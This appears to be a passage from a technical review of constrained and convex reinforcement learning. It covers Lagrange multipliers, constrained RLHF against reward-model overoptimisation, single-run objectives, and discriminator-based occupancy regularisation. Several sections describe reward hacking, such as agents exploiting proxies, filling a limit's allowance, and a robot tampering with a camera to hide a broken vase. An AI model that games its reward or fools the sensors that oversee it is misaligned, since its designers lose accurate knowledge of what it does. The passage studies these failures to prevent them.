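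In one experiment, an agent catches falling balls with a paddle but may spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. An agent trained with the standard method alternated between catching every ball, which kept it on the left too long, and ignoring the balls that fell there. The optimistic agent waited on the right until the last moment, then went to catch the ball. The walking robot learned to walk on its knees. On five control tasks chosen because they make standard methods oscillate, ReLOAD had the highest average score of the methods tested. The score was task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD beat even an agent whose multiplier was fixed at the estimated optimum, as one would expect from Szepesvári's argument. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an established benchmark used such extreme limits that oscillations rarely arose, so good results on it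 are weak evidence that a method prevents oscillation.

Szepesvári instead proposes changing the policy much more slowly than the multiplier. He observes that most papers do the reverse, which makes the policy swing between its extremes in his simulation of a single state with two actions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this switching. It adds the multipliers to the state, and the agent keeps updating them after training, so it changes its behaviour whenever it falls behind on a requirement. This suits a robot that patrols several areas, since it can always go back to a neglected one, but not the vase robot, because one period of "always through" would break the vase permanently.

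### A reward that keeps changing

A limit is a special case of a convex objective, which has no false optima but may not correspond to any fixed reward. Milosevic and Scherf describe a general method that solves such problems as a game between a policy player and a reward player, and they credit it to Zahavy and colleagues, among others.

The method relies on the fact that, at every point, a bowl-shaped function f(μ) equals the highest of its tangent planes. Minimising f is therefore a game in which a reward player picks a tangent plane and a policy player picks an occupancy measure that makes the plane's value as low as possible. Each plane is linear in μ, so the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward. In each round, the reward player can take the slope of f at the average of the occupancy measures so far, and the policy player finds the best policy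 for the resulting reward. The average occupancy measure approaches one that minimises f. With a limit, only the multiplier in the reward changes from round to round.

For a vase robot that maximises the entropy of its occupancy measure, the optimum is at t ≈ 0.58. In each round of the game, the robot earns more reward for whatever it has visited too rarely so far. It therefore switches between its two deterministic policies and, in the long run, chooses "always through" in about 58% of rounds. This lets a designer use existing learning algorithms for a goal that none of them was built for, but the designer must deploy the average behaviour rather than the last policy, as with multipliers.

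### Asking which things may change

Someone has to decide what to limit. In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed that an agent should ask its user. Their agent has a list of features of its environment, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. It knows that it may change some of them and must not change others, but it is unsure about the rest. It treats every uncertain feature as off limits until the user gives permission.

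Each combination of permissions gives a linear programme over occupancy measures, in which the agent spends no time in states where a forbidden feature has changed. The agent can compare the solutions to find out which permissions would affect its plans. The robot's best proxy return is 0.5 if it may not break the vase and 1 if it may, so asking about the vase is worthwhile, unlike asking about a lamp that no good plan would touch. If the agent may ask only a few questions, it chooses the set that minimises its worst-case regret, meaning the most return it could still miss by being too cautious.

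The user only has to say whether the robot may break the vase, not how much the vase is worth. But the agent can ask only about features on its list. If an effect isn't on the list, the agent won't ask about it and no constraint forbids it.

### Limits on reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well under a reward model, which predicts how people would rate the language model's answers. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training from pushing each reward model's score beyond the range where it is a useful proxy for people's ratings.

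The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. Of the two proxies, one measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers evaluated the results with an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity instead of human ratings. When they optimised either proxy alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value at the peak its proxy point. Because the proxies are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, and using that pair worked better.

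The most obvious design, maximising both proxies but capping each at its proxy point, did worse than the other constrained methods. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The two best designs instead kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2, as measured by KL divergence, while constraining the proxies. One required each proxy to be at least at its proxy point, and the other required it to be exactly there. Both scored higher on the evaluation than standard training with fixed proxy weights, and the exact version was slightly better at the end.

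The comparison used five training runs per method, after ten preliminary runs to find the fixed weights or the proxy points. Raising or lowering the proxy points by 10% reduced the final score. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method was more stable than the fixed weights, which suited only the original length. The researchers also searched for the proxy points during a single run, occasionally checking the evaluation score, and got strong results with much less computation.

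In the triangle, suppose the base policy is uniform and the designer asks for the policy closest to it in KL divergence that reaches a given proxy return. True return peaks at 0.48 when the proxy target is 0.845. True return is 0.47 if the target is 10% lower and 0.44 if the target is 10% higher.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.52 selects the same policy as the target of 0.845. The vase world's tie does not occur here because KL divergence is curved, so each weight has a single best policy. The advantage of the constrained method is therefore that it is easier to calibrate. A designer can read a proxy's value off a graph and set it as the target, whereas the right weight depends on the scale of every proxy and on how long training lasts.

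To draw that graph, the designer needs the true evaluation, or something close to it. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point out that the methods they compare against share it. Their evidence also comes from one small model, one dataset and two simple proxies.

Researchers have since developed both parts of the approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the constrained method as a baseline, this time with a learned reward model, and proposes penalising answers that the reward model's training data don't support. This shifts the focus from limiting how high the proxy score goes to identifying where the proxy can be trusted. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates to language models, maximising one preference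 while setting minimum scores for others, such as safety. Neither line of work has removed the underlying problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists reward hacking among the central concerns of RLHF and recommends checking the final system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts, whatever its reward-model score.

### Does a limit prevent gaming?

A constraint reduces the set of policies the agent can choose from, but it doesn't improve the proxy. Under nearly any useful constraint, the remaining set contains a small ball of policies, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards still applies. If the constraint measures the wrong thing, the agent can exploit it too. For example, a cap on the mass of waste from Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant would let the agent fill its allowance with the most toxic kind.

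Even when a limit is on the right thing, the agent has an incentive to use all of it. Suppose going around the vase were almost as good as going through, with a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.5. Under the 9% limit, the robot would still choose t = 0.1, gaining 0.001 in proxy return and losing 0.071 in true return. A penalty of 0.02 per trip would have stopped it from going through. The optimum also leaves no margin for error. If the robot's actual probability of breaking the vase is 0.02 instead of 0.011, the vase is broken 15% of the time. The limit also holds only on average over runs, so it does not bound how bad a single run can be.

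Paternain and colleagues argue that a constraint is often considerably simpler to specify than a penalty weight, because a weight has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces. Szepesvári gives the example of a government that wants to slow a virus without damaging the economy. Officials may know how many patients the hospitals can treat, but have no agreed figure for how much economic output to give up to prevent one infection.

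Limits also work better when the designer underestimates how much the robot gains by breaking the vase. Suppose going around the vase earned nothing, so that breaking it gained the robot twice as much. With a linear penalty of 0.6, which was enough before, the robot would now always go through. With the squared penalty, the time with a broken vase would double to 18%, while the limit would keep it at 9%.

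A designer can use both a constraint and a penalty. With the 9% limit and a penalty of 0.1 per trip, the robot leaves the vase alone when going around barely reduces its reward, and stays within the limit when going around reduces it a lot.

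## What does an occupancy measure leave out?

The 9% limit on time with a broken vase holds on average over runs, and two robots can meet it in very different ways. A one-off robot makes a single random choice before its first trip. With probability 0.1 it goes through the vase on that trip, and otherwise it never does. A steady robot goes through with probability 1/91, or about 0.011, on every trip while the vase is intact. Both have the occupancy measure (0.9, 0.01, 0.09), so they score the same on any objective that depends only on that measure.

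| | One-off robot | Steady robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average true return | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Vases broken in an endless run | 10% | 100% |
| Vases broken if the run has a 10% chance of ending after every trip | 10% | 10% |
| Runs with the vase broken for more than 9% of discounted time | 10% | 22% |
| Average squared share of time with a broken vase | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| Average true return in the worst 10% of runs | 0.28 | 0.35 |

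How much this matters depends partly on what the discount factor γ represents. If it reflects a real chance that the run ends, the robots break the same number of vases and differ only in when they break them. If the designer chose γ for convenience and the robot will work for years, the steady robot is more likely than not to have broken its vase by the 63rd trip, and it will break it eventually.

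This ambiguity arises only when a robot has memory, which the one-off robot needs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure give every possible course of events the same probability.

### One run is not the average

Expected return is the same whether a designer averages the occupancy measure over runs and then scores it, or scores each run and then averages the scores. With a curved objective, the two methods can give different results. For either robot, squaring the average share of time with a broken vase gives 0.0081. For the one-off robot, squaring the share in each run and then averaging gives 0.081, ten times as much. When the cost is bowl-shaped, the cost of the average measure is never higher than the average cost of the runs,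 and it is usually lower.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that most work on convex objectives optimises the average measure, although many agents act only once or a few times. A trading strategy, for example, gets one run in the real market. The paper gives an upper bound on the loss from optimising the average measure in such cases, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The problem does not affect ordinary rewards or linear limits.

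In one test, an agent had six steps to spread its time evenly over three states. The best policy for the average occupancy measure randomised in every state, so some runs came out uneven. Optimising for a single run instead gave a deterministic policy that used the agent's history and achieved an even spread every time.

The same thing happens in the vase world if the goal is to maximise entropy. The memoryless robot that maximises the entropy of the average measure goes through with probability 0.12 on each trip, which gives an entropy of about 0.87. Its individual runs have an average entropy of only about 0.66, because it often breaks the vase much too early or too late. A robot that goes around exactly five times and then through has an entropy of 0.87 in every run.

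Mutti and colleagues expected the difference to fade when runs never end. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that it can persist with discounting. In their example, the agent's first move takes it to one of two states, where it stays forever, and the cost is the sum of the squared shares of discounted time spent in each state. If the agent picks each of the two states with probability 1/2 and γ = 0.9, the cost is 0.415 for the average measure but 0.82 for a single run. When the cost is computed from the pooled visits of K runs, the excess falls to 0.405/K.

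Without discounting, the excess disappears if every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. It can remain if different runs can get stuck in different places, because we learn nothing about one place from more time spent in another.

Linear limits avoid this problem only because they are also averages. A designer may want every run to stay within 9%, a constraint that operations researchers studied in the 1980s. But in the vase world, a robot that counts its trips can meet this stricter limit by going around the vase on its first 22 trips and breaking it on the 23rd. The robot then breaks the vase in every run, which the designer probably wanted even less.

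### Order and history

Suppose a designer wants the robot to repair whatever it breaks. If the state did not include the vase's condition, a fixed reward for the actions "break" and "repair" could distinguish breaking then repairing from repairing then breaking only through discounting. The vase world does not have this problem, because state B records what happened earlier.

However, this memory is lost if the robot repairs the vase, because a repair leads back to state I, and nothing in that state shows that the vase was ever broken. The rule "never break it twice" therefore needs one more fact in the state. Splitting I into "never broken" and "repaired" is enough, because the designer can then penalise going through in the "repaired" state. The larger MDP has three states instead of two, and the rule is an ordinary linear reward in it.

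A reward machine does this systematically. It is a small memory that updates after every step and selects which table of rewards applies. Subramani and colleagues note that a reward machine can give different rewards to two history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure. For example, it could penalize breaking the vase on any trip after the first, and only the steady robot would ever receive that penalty.

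A finite memory doesn't restore everything. In an endless run, the probability of "never broken" drops from 1 to 0 as soon as p rises above zero. Subramani and colleagues show that discounted reward machines can't reproduce this jump, because their returns change continuously with the policy. The occupancy measure does distinguish perfect safety from everything else, since only perfect safety gives B a share of zero, but it can't distinguish a robot that breaks one vase in ten from one that breaks them all.

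### Goals that no reward expresses

Some of these limits come from reward functions, not occupancy measures. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three classes of goals that a fixed reward on states and actions usually can't express. To express a goal in the paper's sense, a reward must rank all policies correctly. It is easy to find a reward that makes one chosen deterministic policy optimal, but training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters.

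Their first theorem is that a single reward can express a goal combining several rewards only if that goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. The second concerns risk. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs identically, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by finding a reward whose return is, say, the logarithm of the original return. Skalse and Abate's intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a memoryless policy ignores.

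The third theorem covers modal goals, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. "Always be able to return to the start" is an example. In any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses this goal, but no single reward works in all environments. In the vase world, the designer could penalise state B, but that penalty would be wrong in a house where the robot can repair the vase.

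The next table shows how far occupancy measures help with these goals, leaving aside degenerate cases.

| Goal | One fixed reward | With occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest of several returns | No | Yes, as a convex objective |
| Maximise one return after another reaches a threshold | No | Yes, as a linear programme with a limit |
| Give one return strict priority over another | No | Yes, as two linear programmes in turn |
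| Reach as many thresholds as possible | No | Yes, but possibly one linear programme per combination of thresholds |
| Avoid risk in the return of a whole run | No | No, unless the state records more |
| Stay able to return to the start | Only for a known environment | Only for a known environment |

The last row remains because an occupancy measure describes only what an agent does. What the agent could do depends on the transition probabilities, which determine the shape of the whole polytope. Reachability and attainable-utility penalties use those probabilities, and Skalse and Abate cite these penalties as existing methods for modal goals. They also suggest using such goals when an agent trains in a simulator. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state leaves some margin for error if the simulator understates the danger.

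Occupancy measures can also express cyclic preferences. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of comparing a robot's states by position, speed and stability, and preferring whichever state is better on two of the three. State X can then beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because X would need a higher value than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. The researchers instead compare two policies by drawing one state-action pair from each policy's occupancy measure and averaging the preference between them. In the undiscounted problems they study, where each deterministic policy has a single recurring set of states, some memoryless policy is never worse than any alternative on this score, and a linear programme can find it in polynomial time.

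### Bad runs and bad moments

Risk-averse methods often use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst share β of cases. Its value depends on whether a case is a whole run or a moment within one. Over whole runs, with β = 10%, the steady robot does better than the one-off robot (0.35 versus 0.28), a preference that no function of the occupancy measure can produce.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use moments instead. They argue that expected sums neglect catastrophic events in the tails, and they apply measures such as CVaR to the rewards under the occupancy measure. For CVaR, the objective is the maximum over z of

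z − (1/β) Σ μ(s,a) max(z − R(s,a), 0).

For a fixed z this is an ordinary reward problem, so existing training methods work. Lee and colleagues extend the approach to include limits on other rewards. They prove that multipliers give the exact solution under suitable conditions, and they report fewer violations of risk limits in experiments.

In the vase example, both robots spend 9% of discounted time with a true reward of 0.2, and their next worst moments have a reward of 0.5, so the average over the worst 10% of time is 0.23 for both. The method protects against bad moments but does not account for whether they fall in a few terrible runs or are spread over many. That difference may matter most to a hospital that treats each patient once.

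The objective is a maximum of linear functions of μ, so it is convex, and a search for its highest value can stop at a local optimum that is not the best overall. In a small environment without limits, a designer can avoid this by solving one linear programme for each distinct reward value and keeping the best answer.

### Hidden states

So far the states have been facts about the world, but a designer often has only observations. If a camera watches the vase, the robot can break the vase and hold a photograph of an intact one in front of the lens. If occupancy is computed from observations, the robot appears to spend all its time with an intact vase and stays well within the 9% limit. Using the tomato bucket in the gridworlds of Opryshko and colleagues is the same kind of hack.

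Hidden states can also make the set of achievable occupancy measures non-convex for a robot with no memory. Suppose such a robot can't see whether the vase is broken and chooses between the two routes on every trip, but its choice has no effect once the vase is broken. Averaging the occupancy measures of "always around" and "always through" gives a measure whose recovered policy goes through with probability 1/11 while the vase is intact and with probability 1 afterwards. The robot can't follow that policy because it can't tell the two situations apart, so the average isn't an occupancy measure it can achieve.

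Remembering past observations restores convexity, because the robot can then toss a coin before its first trip and stick to the result. Mutti and colleagues show that the single-run problem has the same structure. Its hidden state is the whole history, the agent sees only the latest entry, and memoryless policies are generally not good enough.

Memory helps detect tampering only if the observations contain some evidence of it, such as footage from a second camera or a flicker in the picture. If runs with and without tampering produce identical observations, no state built from those observations can distinguish them, so the designer needs another sensor.

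### Rare disasters

An occupancy measure gives a single act very little weight. At γ = 0.99, an act at step 100 accounts for 0.37% of a run's discounted time. If the act occurs in one run in a thousand, its share of the measure is less than four millionths. A designer who estimates the measure from 100 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing the act.

A linear reward can compensate with a very large penalty if the designer thought of the disaster. Averaging over only the worst 1% of time would still require an enormous penalty, because this disaster would make up only about 0.04% of that time.

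A disaster gets more weight in the occupancy measure if the state records its aftermath. Suppose the robot releases a gas that harms people and then disperses. If the state covers only the air in the room, the harm shows up in only one step. If the state also includes whether anyone has been hurt, every later step counts too, and the disaster's total weight is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99.

### States that training never visits

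A robot that always goes around has a share of zero in B. Suppose one such robot would report the damage if it were in B, and another would hide the pieces. The two have the same occupancy measure and the same return under every reward. Their behavior differs only if someone else breaks the vase after they go into service.

Subramani and colleagues prove this limitation for every ranking based on occupancy measures, including rankings that no formula can express. Adding memory doesn't help, because the robot still never reaches B. The designer can instead start some training runs in B. If 1% of runs begin with a broken vase, B's share is at least 1%, and a suitable reward can favour reporting. This requires no new states, but it covers only situations the designer can think of and set up.

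### Who broke the vase?

The robot shares many environments with people, and state B is the same whoever caused the damage. Splitting it into "broken by the robot" and "broken by a visitor" adds one state and lets the designer penalise only the robot's own breakages. That works when the robot knocks the vase over directly, but if the robot leaves a door open and the wind knocks the vase over, someone has to decide which label applies.

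Comparing occupancy measures with and without the robot doesn't show who caused the damage, because the robot can prevent visitors from breaking things and break as many itself. Ruling that out requires knowing what would have happened in each run without the robot.

### What a richer state costs

The price of memory depends on how much of the past the goal involves. The table starts from an environment with 20 states.

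| What the state must also record | Number of states, at most |
|---|---|
| Whether one event has happened | 40 |
| Whether each of ten events has happened | 20,480 |
| The time, up to 100 steps | 2,000 |
| The full sequence of states over 20 steps | More than 10^26 |

Rules such as "never twice" and deadlines therefore need little extra memory. Single-run objectives can require the full history (the last row). In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) replace the full history with a running total of discounted visits to each state-action pair. This total is easier to update and still sufficient for an optimal policy, but it doesn't reduce the number of states, because each possible history has its own total.

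They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for smooth convex objectives. Their proof builds an environment in which the agent passes a series of numbers and chooses whether to include each one, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the total and a target. The agent can reach zero penalty exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target, and deciding whether any do is a standard hard problem. Optimising the expected occupancy measure avoids this difficulty, because an agent that chooses by coin toss can hit the target on average while missing it in every run.

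An agent can still do well without planning for every possible history. Santos and colleagues' agent searched ahead only from its current situation, simulating 4,000 continuations before each move. Across nine combinations of task and environment, it beat the best policy for the average measure in eight and tied in one. On FrozenLake, a small grid with slippery ice, the average single-run score, where lower is better, fell from 0.48 to 0.40 for exploration and from 0.05 to 0.02 for imitation. The method needs a simulator, and the running total is hard to handle when there are many states and actions.

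## Does the convex picture survive neural networks?

Large state spaces cause problems beyond single-run planning. Most of the results treat a policy as a table in which each state has its own action probabilities. Modern agents use neural networks, where changing one weight changes behaviour in many states at once. The network may be unable to represent some policies, and training may not find the best policy it can represent. Nobody can compute such an agent's occupancy measure exactly. In a continuous world, two runs almost never reach exactly the same state, so it is unclear what staying close to a base policy means.

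### Two doors and one weight

Suppose a robot starts at a door, which it can push or leave. If it pushes, it comes to a second door and has the same choice. Nothing more happens after it leaves the first door or makes its choice at the second. The robot pushes the first door with probability p and, if it reaches the second, pushes that one with probability q. At γ = 0.9, pushing the first door takes up 0.1p of its discounted time, and pushing the second takes up 0.09pq.

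Now suppose the robot's network has a single weight for both doors, so that q = p. The two shares become 0.1p and 0.09p², which trace a curve as p varies. Averaging the occupancy measures of "always push" and "never push" gives shares of 0.05 and 0.045. To get those shares, the robot would have to push the first door half the time and the second door every time, which this network can't represent. With this network, a first share of 0.05 requires p = 0.5, which makes the second share 0.0225. The set of measures the network can achieve is therefore not convex.

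Even with an ordinary linear reward, the return can now have a local maximum that isn't the global one. Suppose pushing the first door gives a reward of −0.54 and pushing the second gives 1. The return is then 0.09(p² − 0.6p), where p is the probability of pushing. Always pushing is best, with a return of 0.036. But the return falls as p rises from 0 to 0.3, so gradient ascent that starts below 0.3 ends at never pushing, with a return of 0.

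The shared weight also causes a problem when the designer sets a limit. Suppose the designer wants the robot to push the second door as much as possible while spending at most 5% of its time pushing the first. With separate probabilities, the robot can spend 4.5% of its time pushing the second door, but with the shared weight it can manage only 2.25%. The Lagrangian still gives 4.5%, at a multiplier of 0.9, so the duality gap is 2.25 percentage points. At this multiplier, p = 0.5 is the network's worst setting, and "always push" and "never push" tie for the best. The designer can close the gap by saving the "always push" and "never push" networks and tossing a coin to choose between them before each run. Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is small for a network that can approximate any policy closely.

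A restricted network can also make a bad proxy look safe. If the proxy rewards pushing the first door and the true reward is for pushing the second, both returns rise with p, so the shared-weight robot can't hack the proxy. A larger network could learn to push only the first door, which gets the full proxy return and no true return. Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers the larger network, whose policies include a small ball, but not the smaller one, whose policies form a curve. A proxy that was safe with a small network may therefore be hackable with a larger one.

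### Hidden convexity

If the policy class is rich enough, an objective that is not concave in the network's weights may still have no local maxima other than global ones. Suppose the objective f is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and some measure μ* scores higher than the current measure μ. Moving from μ straight towards μ* raises f immediately, because a concave function lies on or above the straight line between its values at the two ends. If a small change in the weights can always produce that small move, f has an uphill direction at any weights that are not globally optimal, so any weights where the slope is zero must be globally optimal. This property is called hidden convexity, and in 2020 Junyu Zhang, Alec Koppel and colleagues used it to prove that policy gradients can reach the global optimum for general concave objectives.

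The argument works only if the straight line from μ to μ* stays inside the set of measures the policy class can achieve, and for the shared-weight robot it doesn't. Every small change in μ must also require only a proportionally small change in the weights. This second condition can fail even for a tabular policy.

Suppose the robot again has separate probabilities, starting at p = q = 0.2, and is trained by plain gradient ascent on p and q with the same linear reward. Pushing the first door lowers expected reward until q exceeds 0.6, so p falls while q slowly rises. By the time q reaches about 0.25, p has reached zero and training stops. The robot no longer reaches the second door, so changing q doesn't affect its occupancy measure. Starting a few runs at the second door prevents this, because q then keeps rising until pushing the first door raises expected reward.

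Milosevic and Scherf accept that the map from a network's weights to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so training always seeks a local optimum. One of their figures still describes the map as smooth with a smooth inverse. This can be true when the policy is a table that gives every action positive probability, but not when it is a network in which many settings of the weights give the same policy, because the map then has no inverse.

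They draw an optimistic conclusion from the lack of convexity. Training methods for deep networks already make small local updates, even for ordinary rewards, so a curved objective doesn't make the problem fundamentally different. This seems right, but it means that training a large network can still follow the objective's slope without any guarantee that the slope leads to the best policy.

### Which way is uphill?

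To follow that slope, one needs to know how the occupancy measure changes with the weights θ:

∇_θ μ_π(s,a) = Σ μ_π(s',a') ∇_θ log π(a'|s') M(s,a|s',a'),

where the sum runs over all s' and a', and M is the expected discounted number of visits to (s,a) after starting with a' in s'. M is known as the successor representation. Milosevic and Scherf print an extra factor of (1−γ), which shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

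In the vase world with γ = 0.9, the share of time with a broken vase, as a function of p, has a slope of 7.6 at p = 0.01 and 0.3 at p = 0.5. The same small change in p therefore shifts that share about 25 times as much for the careful robot, which has p = 0.01.

Training a network this way doesn't require computing M. Multiplying the formula by the objective's slope at each state-action pair and summing the results gives the ordinary policy gradient for a reward equal to that slope. Standard training code therefore works for any differentiable objective whose slope it can estimate.

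The path through Ω still depends on the training rule. The table uses the earlier triangle of three actions, with proxy reward (0, 0.8, 1), true reward (0, 1, 0.2), and current policy (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). It compares three rules for raising proxy return, each scaled so that action 1's share falls by 0.01.

| Update | Action 2 | Action 3 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest ascent in Ω | +0.0033 | +0.0067 | +0.0047 |
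| Mirror descent with KL | +0.0065 | +0.0035 | +0.0072 |
| Gradient ascent on softmax weights | +0.0107 | −0.0007 | +0.0106 |

The bottom row uses one weight per action and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. Action 3 has the highest proxy reward, but its probability falls at first because the gradient for a weight shrinks with the probability of its action. Action 3 becomes the most likely action only later, so true return improves for longer before it falls. Karwowski and colleagues' account of why optimisation first helps and then hurts is therefore a useful guide to neural networks, but it does not predict the path they take.

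Mirror descent, in the middle row, maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Milosevic and Scherf show that PPO and similar methods are approximately forms of mirror descent. In these methods, the penalty is the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits.

A small step by that measure can be a large step in Ω. At γ = 0.99, raising the vase robot's p from 0.001 to 0.01 increases its share of time with a broken vase from 9% to 50%. The KL divergence between its old and new action probabilities is only 0.007 while the vase is intact, and zero once it is broken. *Correlated Proxies* trained its traffic agents with a KL target of 0.02 per update, so a step of this size would be normal.

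Milosevic and Scherf argue for measuring training steps in occupancy space instead, and they tested this on a 5 × 5 grid. The task was to find two policies that visit different states while their mixture stays close to a given policy. Updates that used the curvature of the occupancy space came close to the optimum and converged much better than ordinary gradients with a multiplier. They computed a full matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

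### Training a network to tell two policies apart

Occupancy regularisation needs the density ratio L = μ_π/μ_b. In a large environment both measures are unknown, so ORPO, the training method from *Correlated Proxies*, estimates their ratio with a second network called a discriminator.

Each round begins by collecting runs from the current policy and from the base policy. The discriminator gives every state-action pair a score d(s,a), and training adjusts it to minimise

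E_π[log(1 + e^(−d))] + E_b[log(1 + e^d)],

where the averages are over the two occupancy measures. High scores on the current policy's pairs and low scores on the base policy's pairs reduce this loss. At a single pair, setting the derivative to zero gives μ_b e^d = μ_π, so a perfect discriminator has e^d = L.

The algorithm then estimates χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's runs. It replaces the proxy reward R_1 with

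R_1(s,a) − (λ/√χ²)(L(s,a) − 1),

and PPO updates the policy with this adjusted reward. The adjusted reward is the slope of the penalised objective, up to a constant. For a KL penalty, the term subtracted is simply λd.

Suppose the vase robot's base policy has p = 0.01 and its current policy has p = 0.1, with γ = 0.9. The ratio of current to base occupancy is 0.52 for going around the vase and 5.74 both for breaking it and for trips after it is broken, and √χ² is 1.51. The adjusted reward therefore adds 0.32λ for each trip around the vase and subtracts 3.15λ for each trip of the other two kinds. If λ is above 0.144, the next update lowers p.

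The penalty has a sharp point at the base policy, where L − 1 and √χ² are both zero and the adjusted reward is undefined. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, training starts at the base policy, so the first updates depend on noise in the discriminator.

To keep training stable, the researchers capped the penalty on each step. The cap ranged from 0.1 in the pandemic environment to ten billion in the glucose environment, where it was almost certainly too high to matter. Once the penalty reaches the cap, moving further from the base policy doesn't increase it, so a hack with a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

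They also dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating χ². For the earlier example of a policy that spends 1% of its time at a pair where the base policy spends a millionth of its time, the true √χ² is 10, but nearly all of it comes from the highest 1% of values, which the estimate leaves out. An estimate that is too small makes the penalty in the adjusted reward larger, which errs on the side of caution. But a designer who used the same estimate to check the lower bound on true return would be falsely reassured.

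### The largest ratios are the hardest to estimate

Reward hacks tend to lie where the base policy rarely goes, which is also where the discriminator has the fewest examples of the base policy. A batch in the traffic environment contains 40,000 steps. If the steps were independent, a batch would have about a 4% chance of including a particular state-action pair that the base policy visits once in a million steps.

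More data helps, but the loss is also insensitive to errors in large ratios. Estimating a ratio of 10,000 as 5,000 raises the loss nearly 2,000 times less per visit than estimating a ratio of 1 as 0.5. Because the algorithm exponentiates the score d, an error of up to 1 in d can turn a ratio of 1,000 into anything from 370 to 2,700.

*Correlated Proxies* compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio in the glucose environment and found that they agreed well. That check used a policy trained with the penalty, which makes very large ratios less likely.

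*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reran the original code and found that the discriminator's loss in traffic stayed at about 1.4 throughout training. A discriminator that gives every pair a score of zero, and so treats the two policies as identical, has a loss of 2 log 2, or 1.39. The researchers concluded that the discriminator had received too few updates. They trained it for up to 200 passes through the data in each round, and its loss in traffic fell below 0.2. With this change alone, ORPO had better worst-case returns and spent much less time at pairs that the base policy never visits. The extra training lengthened a glucose run from about 7 hours to 37.

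However, a low loss doesn't prove that the ratios are accurate. If a loss of 0.2 were the true minimum, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two policies would be at 86% of its maximum, log 2. Either the agent was behaving almost nothing like the base policy, or the discriminator had partly memorised its batch. The discriminator's loss on fresh runs would help show which.

The worst-case scores in this paper also depend on the discriminator, whose outputs stayed small for every policy in the pandemic and glucose environments. The researchers acknowledge that the discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events. If so, a policy could look robust because the discriminator missed its hack.

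### What the sample-size theorem guarantees

The same paper proves that the discriminator's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples from each policy, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data. The theorem assumes that the discriminator can represent the true ratio, training finds the lowest possible loss, samples are independent, and every ratio lies between two positive limits. But successive steps of a run are not independent, and the upper limit rules out any pair that the base policy never visits.

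The constants matter more than the rate. Suppose every ratio lies between 0.5 and 2, and the designer wants an average error of 0.1. Even with the most favourable values for its other terms, the theorem requires about 16 billion samples. If ratios can range from 0.01 to 100, it requires more than 10^27. Real discriminators probably need far less data, but a designer can't use the theorem to determine when they have enough.

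It also averages the error over the base policy's visits, so it gives almost no weight to the pairs where hacks occur. In the example with √χ² = 10, a discriminator that treated the two policies as identical would estimate √χ² as zero, but its average error would be only 0.02. A useful guarantee would have to limit the error over the current policy's visits.

A further theorem, adapted from a result by Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, combines this error with the error from training the policy. It shows that the worst-case method approaches a policy where the objective's slope is small, as long as the ratio estimates are accurate. It doesn't show that this policy is the best one, or even better than the base policy. The bound multiplies the estimation error by a constant that grows like 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. The constant also grows with the inverse square of the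 base policy's smallest share. The proof treats the Lagrange multipliers in the worst-case reward as fixed, although they change whenever the policy does.

### What counts as the same state?

In a finite table, a policy either visits a state-action pair or doesn't. But in the glucose environment, readings of 100.01 and 100.02 are different states, so no earlier run has reached nearly all the states in a new run. To get a useful ratio, the discriminator has to treat nearby states as similar. If it separates states too finely, harmless behaviour looks new and the penalty blocks it, but if it separates them too coarsely, a hack looks like normal behaviour.

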